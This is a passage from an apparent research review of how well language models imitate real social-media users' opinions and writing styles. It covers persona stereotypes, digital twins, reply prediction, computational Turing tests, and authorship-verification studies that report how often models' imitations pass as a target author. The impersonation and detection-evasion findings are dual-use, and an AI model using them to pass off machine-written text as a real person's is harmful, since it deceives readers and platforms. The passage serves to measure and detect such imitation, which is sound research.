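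A label may also change how a persona talks without changing what it can do. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) gave models the personas of students from different backgrounds and had them answer maths questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Claude's low-income personas scored well above real low-income students, and GPT-5's personas scored the same whatever their background.

Giving a persona an occupation also brings in stereotypes. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that personas were extroverted for every occupation tested except economist. Their personalities were more consistent in surveys, essays and social-media posts than in chat, so the stereotype would also be fairly consistent in a persona's posts.

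Caricature exaggerates a group, while flattening makes its members too alike. One way to measure flattening is the silhouette score, which *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) applies to survey answers. For each person, let a be the average distance between their answers and those of their own group, and b the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is:

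s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. If a person's answers are on average 2 points from their own group's and 4 from the nearest other group's, the score is 0.5. The study used the score to compare simulated people with real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll, and found signs that the models treated group membership as if it determined a person's views. As a remedy, the study proposes giving each persona a life history.

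A model can also introduce stereotypes when it invents the person. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and had them make up someone to fit each set. The people GPT-4o invented were 99% white and 85% agnostic, and about one in a thousand was conservative. The researchers then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a personality scale associated with hostility and nonconformity. The share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 30% to 94%, and the share of progressives from 35% to 98%.

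The models in this study are old, and not all of them showed the effect, since GPT-3.5 made fewer than 1% of its people LGBTQ+ in either case. The questionnaire answers also came from GPT-4o rather than from people. But if a prompt asks a model to invent a few difficult commenters and mentions only a hostile temperament, the model could add an identity it associates with that temperament.

### Matching the average and missing the person

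Survey answers are easier than comments to check person by person, because the real person can answer the same question. Suppose four people rate a plan to ban cars from a shopping street, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and two models predict each person's rating.

| Person | Real answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Bilal | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Carol | 5 | 4 | 7 |
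| Dev | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average error | | 2 | 3 |

Both models get the group's average exactly right and every individual wrong. Model B also reproduces the spread of opinion, because its answers are the real ones assigned to the wrong people. Model A gives everyone the same answer, so it doesn't distinguish Ann from Dev, yet it has the smaller error. A measure of average error therefore favors a model that gives everyone the average answer.

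Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with real people in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin is a language model given enough information about a real person to answer on their behalf. Each twin in this study had one person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, whose measures they had registered in advance, and compared people and twins on 164 outcomes.

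They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. By this measure, Model A above scores 0.67 and Model B scores 0.5. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who answered higher than others had twins that did too. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

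| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 or more answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins were not statistically significantly more accurate than the twins given only demographic facts. They were better at ranking people, but the correlation was still weak, at about 0.20. The twins also varied less than the people they imitated on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of the demographics-only twins than to those people's own answers. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and income. The newer models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1.

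In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) looked for the same pattern in four datasets with a total of more than 400,000 participants. They compared each model with a simple rule that predicts everyone will give the average answer to each question. They also subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the real and the predicted answers, then calculated how much of the remaining variation between people the model explained.

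| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the simple rule | Personal variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, the survey behind those twins | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election surveys | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a set of 210 studies | Socrates, a fine-tuned open model | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

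The simple rule was more accurate than the model in all four, although it contains no information about the person. No model could explain all the variation, because people are not perfectly consistent. When participants in the Twin-2K-500 survey answered the same questions again, typically about four weeks later, their two sets of answers implied a ceiling of 61%. An earlier version of the paper gave the main figures as 3% for the model and 54% for the ceiling.

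Ahn and colleagues then found that only 6% of the variation in answers in Twin-2K-500 came from people's general tendency to answer high or low. Another 55% came from their stable reactions to particular questions, and the rest was noise. This helps to explain why an accurate profile can still mislead a model about a single issue, such as the Hull bus driver's view of parked cars.

### Whether richer data helps

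Supporters of digital twins reply that short profiles contain too little information and that more detail about each person would fix this. Their best-known evidence comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), who built agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. According to Ahn and colleagues, the agents predicted participants' answers to a large US survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

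That result is less impressive than it sounds, because average answers also score well on this kind of measure. In Twin-2K-500, the twins reached 89% of people's own retest accuracy, and the simple rule reached 93%. Peng and colleagues add that the interview data are not public, which makes it hard to check how closely the interviews resembled the survey questions.

Richer data helps somewhat. In Ahn and colleagues' analysis of the 19 studies, models explained 0.1% of the personal variation when given no information about the person, 2.2% when given demographic facts, and 4.4% when given the full set of answers. The amount of text seems to matter less than its content. Peng and colleagues replaced the full record with a summary about a tenth as long, and the summary worked about as well.

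The most useful information was what the person had said before on the same topic. In Twin-2K-500, people's own earlier answers to a question captured 58% of their stable reactions to particular questions, while the model, which never saw those answers, captured 10%. The model did much better on ten policy questions than on the rest. This suggests that an old post on the same topic would help more in imitating a real account than another page of biography, although the evidence comes from survey answers rather than online comments.

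Fine-tuning on other people's answers did not make up for missing information about the target. One version of Socrates explained 7.6% of the personal variation in the studies used to train it but only 0.7% in new ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.8% in the new studies. The fine-tuned model had probably learned patterns specific to the studies it was trained on.

*The Persona Fidelity Gap* (2026) used data from about 268,000 Amazon reviewers to test personas based on people's actual behavior. It represented each reviewer's preferences as a point in a mathematical space, with similar tastes close together. Personas built from a real reviewer's history matched the overall distribution of preferences about 30 times more closely than personas the model had freely invented. They also predicted which products people would prefer with 72% to 85% accuracy.

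Even so, these personas covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real preference range. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical preferences, personas in the same group scored 0.94 to 0.99 with each other, while matched real users scored 0.56 to 0.68. Checking each persona's product rankings would not have revealed this lack of variety, because near-identical personas could still rank products well.

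## Comparisons with what real users wrote

Comments are harder to score than survey answers or product rankings because a comment can be any text. Researchers testing individual fidelity therefore have to decide what counts as close to the user's real comment.

### Hiding a reply and predicting it

Researchers usually give a model a post and some information about a user, then compare the reply it writes with the user's real reply to that post. The information must not include the real reply, because the model could copy it.

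Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, applied this design to two Reddit communities from the 2016 US presidential election, one supporting Donald Trump and the other Hillary Clinton. They gave GPT-4 a user's comments from 2015 and a 2016 thread the user had replied to, and had it write that user's reply. They did this for 487 users and more than 10,000 comments.

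*Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026) describes two versions of the task for r/science, a Reddit forum, that differ in how much context the model gets. In one, the model gets only the comments that came before the hidden one. In the other, it also gets the comments that came after. Later comments can reveal much of what the hidden one said, since someone may quote it or argue with it, but an impersonator joining a live thread would have only the earlier comments.

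Schwager and colleagues call their version conditioned comment prediction. The English and German data are replies on X, mostly from people interested in politics. The Luxembourgish data are reader comments on the website of RTL, Luxembourg's main news broadcaster. The researchers kept only direct replies to a post or article and removed any with links or images. For each of the 650 test users per language, they hid the most recent reply in the sample, then gave the model the user's earlier exchanges, the model-written biography, or both. They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral, three open models with about 8 billion parameters each.

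### How to score a match

Word overlap is the simplest measure. One common version, ROUGE-1, counts the single words that two texts share:

overlap = 2 × shared words / (words in real reply + words in generated reply)

A related measure, BLEU, also counts shared phrases. Neither gives any credit for saying the same thing in different words.

Embedding distance is meant to solve this. It compares the lists of numbers, called embeddings, that software uses to represent the meaning of each text. If the two lists are a and b, the distance is:

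distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If the lists are treated as arrows, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. Two arrows pointing the same way have a distance of 0, and the maximum distance is 2. Some researchers report the cosine as a similarity, so higher is better. Different embedding software produces different scales, so a distance from one study can't be compared with a similarity from another.

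Two of Schwager and colleagues' examples, including the complaint about a meeting, show how the measures work in practice. Llama 3.1 generated both in English, with the user's biography and history in the prompt.

| | Sweets | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Complains that Skittles "have gone completely woke" | Complains about a meeting that could have been an email |
| Real reply | "Never really liked Skittles. Now I know why. Pathetic" | "Story of my life", with a laughing emoji |
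| Model with prompt only | Swears, then adds "I bet you are a total loser in life" | "That is annoying." |
| Distance | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Model after fine-tuning | "Now I know why I never liked them" | "You should be grateful you have a job." |
| Distance | 0.08 | 0.58 |

In the first example, fine-tuning helped. The real reply has nine words and the fine-tuned reply has eight. They share six, so the overlap is 12/17, or 0.71. The prompted reply shares only "I" with the real one and scores 0.09. The fine-tuned model also gets the user's attitude right, and the embedding distance is correspondingly lower.

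In the second example, fine-tuning made the reply worse. Neither reply shares a word with "Story of my life", so both have an overlap of 0, although one sympathises with the complainer and the other scolds them. Embedding distance separates them, but it is a crude measure. The insult in the first example is only slightly further from the real reply than "That is annoying" is in the second. The prompted model's average distance in English was 0.42, so its typical reply was further from the real one than that insult was.

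Classifier accuracy tests plausibility, with software as the judge, and does not involve the hidden reply. Researchers train the software on comments labelled as human or machine-written, then measure how often it labels new ones correctly. If half the new comments are human, guessing gives 50%. The next section covers tests of whether a text has one particular author's style.

### Descriptions against past posts

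Schwager and colleagues directly compared description-based and history-based prompting in English, using Llama 3.1. The length ratio in the table is the length of the generated replies divided by the length of the real ones.

| Information about the user | Length ratio, prompt only | Distance, prompt only | Distance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.42 | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 4.91 | 0.513 | 0.407 |
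| Past exchanges | 1.12 | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Both | 1.11 | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Without fine-tuning, history worked much better than a biography, and adding the biography to the history helped little. Schwager and colleagues conclude that researchers should use real posts wherever they have them and not rely on a biography alone.

Part of the gap comes from the format of the replies rather than the person being imitated. The model with only a biography wrote replies almost five times too long, because the prompt told it to comment on the content and set no limit. Stating a number of words, as SynthPAI's prompts do, would have prevented this. Past exchanges show the model what a reply on X looks like as well as what this user thinks. Schwager and colleagues suggest supplying other people's comments when the target's are unavailable, to keep the format right. They did not compare the target's history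 with a stranger's, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from information about the target.

The biography did bring the replies closer in meaning to what real users wrote, from 0.615 to 0.513, even though the replies got longer. A description therefore seems to give a model some guidance on content but very little on style, which fits Doan and colleagues' finding that a one-line description hardly changed a message's style.

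*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* reports a related comparison for a model trained to pass as a given user. The model sounded about as much like the user when given a summary of the user's history as when given the history itself. With only the summary, though, it was worse at reproducing what the user had said, and on Reddit its replies also fitted the thread and the user less well. A summary keeps general habits but leaves out details, such as what someone wrote about parked cars two years ago.

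The prompted Llama's replies settled at a realistic length with about five example posts. After fine-tuning, word overlap with the real replies was still rising at 29 posts, the most that Schwager and colleagues tried.

### What fine-tuning adds, and what it can lose

In the right-hand column of the table, fine-tuning with no information about the user cut the distance from 0.615 to 0.418. Adding the biography and the history reduced it only slightly more, to 0.397. About nine-tenths of the total improvement therefore came from learning how people on X reply to posts, rather than from knowing who was replying. A good score for a fine-tuned model is mostly evidence that it can write a typical reply, although an average can hide important cases, since a reversed opinion may change the distance only slightly.

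The benefit of fine-tuning also depended on the language. These are Llama 3.1's results with both the biography and the history:

| Language | Phrase overlap (BLEU), before and after | Distance, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.053 → 0.083 | 0.420 → 0.397 |
| German | 0.065 → 0.095 | 0.509 → 0.504 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.007 → 0.009 | 0.579 → 0.605 |

In English, fine-tuning brought the models' replies closer to the real ones in both wording and meaning. In German, the wording came closer but the meaning hardly did. In Luxembourgish, all three models moved further from the real meaning, even though their replies looked more like real comments in form. Ministral is the clearest example. Before fine-tuning, its Luxembourgish replies were three times too long. Afterwards they were about the right length and shared more words with the real ones, but their distance from the real meaning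 rose from 0.583 to 0.597.

Schwager and colleagues repeated the measurement with LuxEmbedder, embedding software built for Luxembourgish, and found the same loss, so the loss is unlikely to come from the main embedding software handling the language poorly. Results are hard to compare across the three languages because readers of a news site may be less predictable than X users, but this does not affect the comparison before and after fine-tuning within a language. Training on all three languages together made no difference.

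Fine-tuning can also fail to capture users' opinions in better-resourced settings. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate the replies of real users on YouTube, Reddit, Medium and elsewhere. The fine-tuned models copied users' tone well but often took the opposite side, and they scored worst of the methods tested. Wu and colleagues blame the training, which rewards a model for predicting each next word. A model can easily learn a user's emoji habit this way because it recurs across comments, but the user's stance on a policy affects only a few words and has to be worked out afresh for each post.

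### Sounding human and saying what the user said

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) measured both detectability and meaning. A computational Turing test replaces the human judge with software. The study used 250 users on X, 492 users of the Reddit forum r/politics, and 59 groups of similar accounts on Bluesky, with 20 replies for each user or group. Nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, wrote one-sentence replies. Eight had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

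When models were given a persona description that GPT-4o had written from the user's past replies, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. For most models, its accuracy was about the same or slightly higher with the description than with a bare request for a reply. Adding real examples of the user's replies lowered accuracy by roughly 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect. Even for the best version of each model, accuracy was far above the 50% expected from guessing. Base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones, perhaps because tuning pulls a model towards a single assistant's voice.

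These percentages probably overstate how well the classifier would work in practice. Pagan and colleagues trained it on labelled output from the same models it was tested on, which a platform would not normally have. The models were also told to write one sentence, which may have made some of their replies easier to spot because real users had no such limit.

The replies that were hardest to detect were less similar to the user's real reply. The table gives the median cosine similarity between the two, where higher values mean they are more similar.

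| Platform | With persona description | In the least detectable versions |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| X | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Pagan and colleagues see this as a basic conflict between style and meaning. For example, a reply like "lol sure" would pass as human under almost any post but match few of the real replies. A careful paragraph about the post's subject might cover the user's point but sound like a chatbot.

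The drops are small, however, and another study did not find the conflict. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* compared a model trained to be indistinguishable from the user with one trained to match the content of the user's reply. The first model was better at passing as the user in chat conversations and on Reddit, according to a language-model judge, and the two matched the content about equally well. The conflict may therefore come from the models and prompts that Pagan and colleagues used rather than from imitation in general.

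Emotion was hardest to imitate. Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on interpretable features, such as word length, emoji, hashtags and a toxicity score. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model. In the less detectable versions, emoji and hashtags mattered less, but toxicity became relatively more important on X and Reddit. Differences in emotional vocabulary also persisted, mainly in positive words on X and Bluesky and in negative words on Reddit.

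In Cirulli and colleagues' election study, 22% of the users' histories in the pro-Trump community opposed Trump, but comments against him almost disappeared when GPT-4 wrote as these users. When the researchers gave GPT-4 invented histories, a supportive one led to supportive comments more than half the time, while a hostile one led to hostile comments less than 30% of the time. At most about 1% of comments contained violent language. GPT-4 did both the writing and the classifying, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the tendency away from hostility matches the politeness that Chakraborty and colleagues found in their Reddit personas.

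The generated comments also clustered separately from the real ones when Cirulli and colleagues plotted the embeddings, although the researchers had trouble telling samples apart by eye. The generated comments were most spread out when written without any user history, and adding a different history for each user made them more alike.

*RedditPersona* found a different trade-off, between sounding like a particular group and sounding real. It imitates communities rather than individuals, using 16 million comments from 112 Reddit forums about city life and well-being. The researchers grouped users into communities in five ways, such as by forum or topic. For each way, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the ten largest communities, naming the community in the prompt. They then measured how well software could identify the intended community of a generated comment, and how closely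 the generated text as a whole resembled real text.

| Communities defined by | Recognisability (guessing is about 0.1) | Resemblance to real text (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| Links between users who share forums | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| Links and writing combined | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| Who replies to whom | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| What users write about | 0.132 | 0.205 |

The five versions rank in exactly opposite order in the two columns. This may be because the model exaggerated whatever made a forum distinctive, as models did with social class when a prompt named it. But each version also learned from a different set of users, and some sets may have been harder to imitate. The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from only five versions of one small model.

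### One real reply out of many possible ones

On another day, the person who wrote "Story of my life" might have written "every single week". A user may also have been reacting to something the model wasn't given, such as a news report that morning. None of these studies had users reply to the same post twice, as survey researchers did with their questions, so we don't know how far apart a user's own two replies would be. A distance of 0.397 could be close to the best possible or far from it. Comparisons between methods are safer, because the same unpredictability affects every method.

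Chance also affects any single attempt by the model. When Pagan and colleagues had each model write 20 replies and picked the one closest to the real reply, the median similarity on X rose from 0.19 to 0.32. Picking the best of 20 would improve almost any score, and it requires knowing the real reply. But the result shows that a model that misses on one attempt may come much closer on another.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is one of several attempts to test imitation without requiring one exact reply. It uses multiple-choice questions. The social-media part covers 2,000 users of a Chinese microblogging site. The model reads about 15 of a user's past posts and a new post, then tries to pick the user's real reply from four options. The other three are real replies by other people to similar posts. In a second version, the model writes its own reply, and GPT-5 chooses whether that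 reply or one of the same three suits the user best. Random choice would score 25% in both versions.

| Model | Picks the user's real reply | Judge picks the model's own reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.9% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.6% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 46.9% | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.9% | 37.5% |

Models were better at recognising a user's reply than at writing one. Across the whole test, which also covers private chats and characters from novels, they did best on vocabulary and opinions and worst on tone and on recalling facts about the person they were imitating.

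The questions were easier than a random sample would have been, because Du and colleagues started with about 8,000 and favoured those where the real reply resembled the user's history more than the alternatives did. They conclude that models still fall well short of people, but their social media comparison used only 50 questions. GPT-5 got 60% of these right and three human experts averaged 64%, a difference of two questions, which is too small to show that either is better.

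Another approach scores the points a reply makes. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, Humanual, has a language model compare the key points of the generated and real replies. It also scores six aspects separately: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication. By this standard, "bad idea" and "not a good start" can express the same disagreement. Scores were still low, with an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model averaging about 10 out of 100 and HumanLM, which Wu and colleagues trained on these aspects, averaging 13.

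People were more generous when they judged imitations of themselves. Wu and colleagues had 111 participants answer questions about their values and style, write a reply to a Reddit post about a personal problem, and then rate how similar three models' replies were to their own. HumanLM's replies averaged 6.5 out of 10. The automatic judge had given it about 26 out of 100 on the benchmark's posts about personal problems. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that users accept replies as similar even when they would score low in an automatic comparison. The participants did not rate other people's replies, so some of the 6.5 may reflect opinions that most readers of the post would share.

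Scoring by meaning could reward a comment that makes the user's point but supports it with an invented life story. Zhang and colleagues therefore instruct their judge to deduct heavily when a comment makes up facts about the user. They also score style, consistency with the user's history and naturalness separately, so a comment that imitates the user's punctuation well still scores poorly on meaning if it gets their opinion wrong.

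All these methods depend on a language model's judgement. Du and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5, against human experts on 50 items and found that it agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but the experts themselves often disagreed about which reply suited a user.

### Whether newer models do better

Most of this evidence comes from models that were small even when the studies appeared, and none of it comes from the leading models of late 2026. Whether the results apply to those newer models depends on the part of the task.

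Size alone has not made models much better at sounding like users. In Pagan and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was no harder to detect than the 8-billion one. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* found that GPT-5 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 were little better than an 8-billion-parameter model at passing as the target user. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5 wrote long, hedged replies that read like an assistant's. On Reddit, the length of GPT-5's replies raised its score for content, because a longer reply covers more of the points the user might have made.

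Content seems to improve more. In *TwinVoice*, GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 35% of real replies and Claude Sonnet 4 recognised 54%. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) predicts rapid gains from scale on most tests of opinion and behaviour, especially for groups well represented in English text on the web. It predicts less reliable gains elsewhere, so Luxembourgish may continue to lag. Schwager and colleagues leave open whether a larger model would avoid the loss of meaning they found in Luxembourgish. In English, increasing the size of their fine-tuned Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters reduced the distance only from 0.420 to 0.408.

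How a model is trained may matter more than its size. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) judged simulated users by how good an assistant became after practising with them. Larger models made better simulated users when fine-tuned on real people's messages, but not when only prompted to play a role. Training on data other than comments can also help. In *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict price movements in prediction markets, where people bet on events, by reasoning about how different groups would react to the news. On tests that included Humanual, it beat several models trained on individuals' replies, though it had no such training itself.

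Some familiar faults persist in 2026 models, but how severe they are depends heavily on the simulation software. *ThreadBench* (2026) compared simulated discussions with real threads, using GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With the OASIS simulator, the typical GPT-5.4 mini comment was 38 to 82 words long, depending on the subject, and DeepSeek's was longer. Real comments typically had 14 to 27 words. Between 23% and 44% of OASIS comments opened with a word of agreement such as "yeah" or "exactly", compared with 6% to 9% of real ones. The share for SynthPAI's method was 20% to 34%. A third simulator, ThreadPDG, used the same two models, but its typical comment length was within six words of the real one, and 5% to 8% of its comments opened in agreement. These are averages over whole threads, so they do not measure how accurately the simulators imitated any one user.

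## Tests of individual writing style

A generated comment can express the target user's opinion without sounding like anything the user would write. Forensic linguists have long compared writing styles to help courts determine who wrote a text. In authorship attribution, they pick the most likely author from a list of candidates. In authorship verification, they compare a disputed text with texts known to be by one person and judge whether that person wrote it too. Researchers now run these tests on text from language models. If a model imitates someone's style well, verification software should classify its output as that person's writing.

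### How linguists tell authors apart

Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife Debbie on a round-the-world cruise, then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Zeng and Nini (2026) recount the case in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*. They explain that forensic linguists could still tell the two writers apart because Debbie's semicolons had a different grammatical function from Jamie's.

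*How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?* (Jemama and Kumar, 2025) lists classic clues to a writer's style, many of them hard to notice. They include punctuation, sentence structure, short sequences of letters, and the frequency of function words such as "the", "of" and "but". Writers choose these mostly without thinking, and need them whatever the subject. Topic words are less reliable, since any two people who write about buses will use "bus". Some software therefore replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels, so that "The driver slammed the door" becomes "the NOUN VERB the NOUN".

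Nini, Halvani and Graner (2024), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, compare how likely a text is given one author's grammar and given the grammar of a reference population:

λ = P(text | this author's grammar) / P(text | the population's grammar)

A ratio of 100 means the text is 100 times as likely given the author's grammar. A ratio below 1 is evidence that someone else wrote the text. Analysts often report the ratio's logarithm, which is positive when the evidence favours the same author and negative when it favours a different one.

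### How a same-author threshold works

Other verification software uses embeddings, as the content comparisons in the previous section do, but trains them differently. LUAR, which several of these studies use, was trained on millions of Reddit posts to give similar embeddings to texts by the same author. A short distance between two LUAR embeddings therefore suggests a shared author, rather than a shared meaning as in the content comparisons.

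The software still needs a cut-off distance for deciding whether two texts have the same author. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, found one using Amazon product reviews of about 700 words each. They measured the cosine distance between two reviews by the same person, for 2,144 reviewers, and between 2,144 pairs of reviews by different people. The average was 0.20 for the same person and 0.37 for different people, and a threshold of 0.26 best separated the two groups. By this standard, two reviews 0.22 apart would count as the work of one person, and two reviews 0.31 apart as the work of different people.

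The threshold misclassifies some same-author pairs and some different-author pairs, because two reviews by one person can differ more than two reviews by different people. A random same-author pair is closer than a random different-author pair about 96% of the time.

Accuracy also depends on the amount of text. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) applied LUAR to blog posts averaging about 200 words. On the same measure, LUAR scored 76% with single posts and 96% with five posts combined. Jemama and Kumar's own software was right about 70% of the time for texts under 50 words and 90% for texts over 1,000. Many social-media comments are shorter than 50 words, so verification is weak evidence about a single comment but much more useful for an account with dozens of them.

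### Everyday authors in four kinds of text

Famous authors are a poor test of imitation, because a model may have seen their work in training. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, instead used 400 everyday authors: 50 journalists, 150 Enron employees, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. GPT-4.1 summarised one of an author's real texts. Six other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then used the summary and five of the author's other texts to write a new version in the author's style. The real texts averaged 300 to 600 words, depending on the kind of text.

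Wang and colleagues scored the results in four ways:

- **Attribution:** software trained on the authors' real texts named the five likeliest authors, and the imitation succeeded if the target was among them.
- **Verification:** other software compared the imitation with the original text and judged whether one person had written both.
- **Style model:** this measured how far the imitation was from the author's usual habits, using countable features such as types of word.
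- **AI detection:** GPTZero, a commercial detector, judged whether a human had written the text.

The table averages the four models that Wang and colleagues ran both with and without the five samples.

| Kind of text | Attribution, without → with samples | Verification, without → with samples | Judged human, with samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 86% → 90% | 94% → 96% | 13% |
| Email | 28% → 60% | 85% → 96% | 32% |
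| Reddit | 19% → 30% | 53% → 61% | 9% |
| Blogs | 18% → 40% | 9% → 19% | 7% |

Attribution and verification scores are both much higher for news and email than for forum posts and blogs. Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a personal style in structured formats but struggle with informal writing.

However, most of the difference existed before the models saw any samples. A model given only a summary of one article still passed verification 94% of the time. Wang and colleagues put the similar attribution result down largely to topic, because journalists tend to keep to the same subjects. Topic probably inflated the verification scores too, because the imitation and the original had the same content. The samples raised the verification score by about 3 points for news, 11 for email, 8 for Reddit and 10 for blogs.

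The style model also ranked the four kinds of text differently. In a smaller follow-up with three models, 83% of the blog imitations were closer to the target's habits than to other authors', about the same as the bloggers' real posts (82%). For news, 60% of imitations and 69% of real articles were closer to the target's habits. The models may therefore have imitated bloggers better than journalists on countable features.

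Increasing the number of writing samples from two to ten barely changed any of the four measures. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made attribution worse, and for email it fell from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suggest that such a narrow selection shows less of the writer's range. An old post on the same topic may help a model predict someone's opinion, as the survey evidence suggested, but it can be a poor guide to their style.

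### Style profiles and sample posts

Wang and colleagues gave the models only sample texts. Sawant also tested a written profile of each blogger's style, with 50 bloggers and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3. Each time, the model wrote from a neutral summary of a real post. The table shows how similar the results were to the target blogger's posts, as measured by LUAR, and how many of the blogger's style traits a language-model judge found in each text.

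| Text | LUAR similarity | Traits found by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| The same blogger's other posts | 0.756 | 43% |
| A different blogger's posts | 0.626 | 39% |
| Model with five sample posts | 0.508 | 43% |
| Model with a style profile | 0.502 | 54% |
| Model with no information about the blogger | 0.484 | 38% |

Measured by LUAR, the imitations were less similar to the target blogger's writing than a different blogger's posts were, and the style profile worked about as well as the samples. A fourth version, which added word statistics and examples of styles to avoid, did no better.

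The judge gave the style profile clearly higher scores, but these can't be a good measure of imitation, because it also rated the profile's output above the bloggers' own writing. Sawant attributes this to circularity in the test. A language model wrote the profile from the most noticeable features of a blogger's posts, and the judge drew up its list of traits in the same way, so a text that followed the profile would contain many of the traits on the list.

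Zeng and Nini suggest that LUAR's scores could be low because the texts are machine-written as well as because they don't match the author's style. Sawant (2026) argues against this in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, a workshop version of the same study. When LUAR compared generated texts only with each other, it was good at separating imitations of one blogger from imitations of another. This is evidence that the imitations captured something of each target's style, but a general machine style could still have lowered all of their scores.

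### Six models and 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models available in January 2026, newer than those in these other studies. They picked the 100 Amazon reviewers whose own reviews were most alike, so that each had a stable style to imitate. The average distance between two reviews by the same reviewer was only 0.13.

For each reviewer, a model received three reviews and wrote a new one of 600 to 900 words about a different kind of product. It then repeated the task with three other reviews by that person. The simple prompt told the model to learn the reviewer's style and write a new review. The detailed prompt specified sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone, and it forbade copying sentences or phrases. The test produced 2,400 reviews in total. A review passed if its distance from the samples was below the 0.26 threshold. Each cell in the table gives the figure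 for the simple prompt first, then the figure for the detailed one.

| Model | Average distance | Passed as the target | Sentences copied exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 / 0.30 | 29% / 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 / 0.37 | 2% / 3% | 11 / 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0% / 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0% / 0% | 34 / 47 |
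| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 / 0.53 | 3% / 0% | 38 / 2 |

Five of the six models almost always failed. Claude's reviews were about as far from the target's as a stranger's would be, and those from GPT, DeepSeek and Grok were even farther. The detailed prompt made little difference to most models and made Grok clearly worse.

The models also had recognisable styles of their own. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to identify the source of a review, either a person or one of the six models, using only the review's words and word pairs. It was correct 87% of the time.

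### Why copying is not imitation of style

Gemini seemed to succeed with about a third of its reviews, but it copied heavily from the samples, even when the prompt forbade this. To measure how often the reviewers repeated their own sentences, Gupta and Ishihara checked three of each person's reviews against the other three. They found 58 exact repeats across all 100 people, compared with 690 to 743 for Gemini.

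To catch partial copying, they also compared three-word sequences:

overlap = sequences in both sentences / different sequences in either sentence

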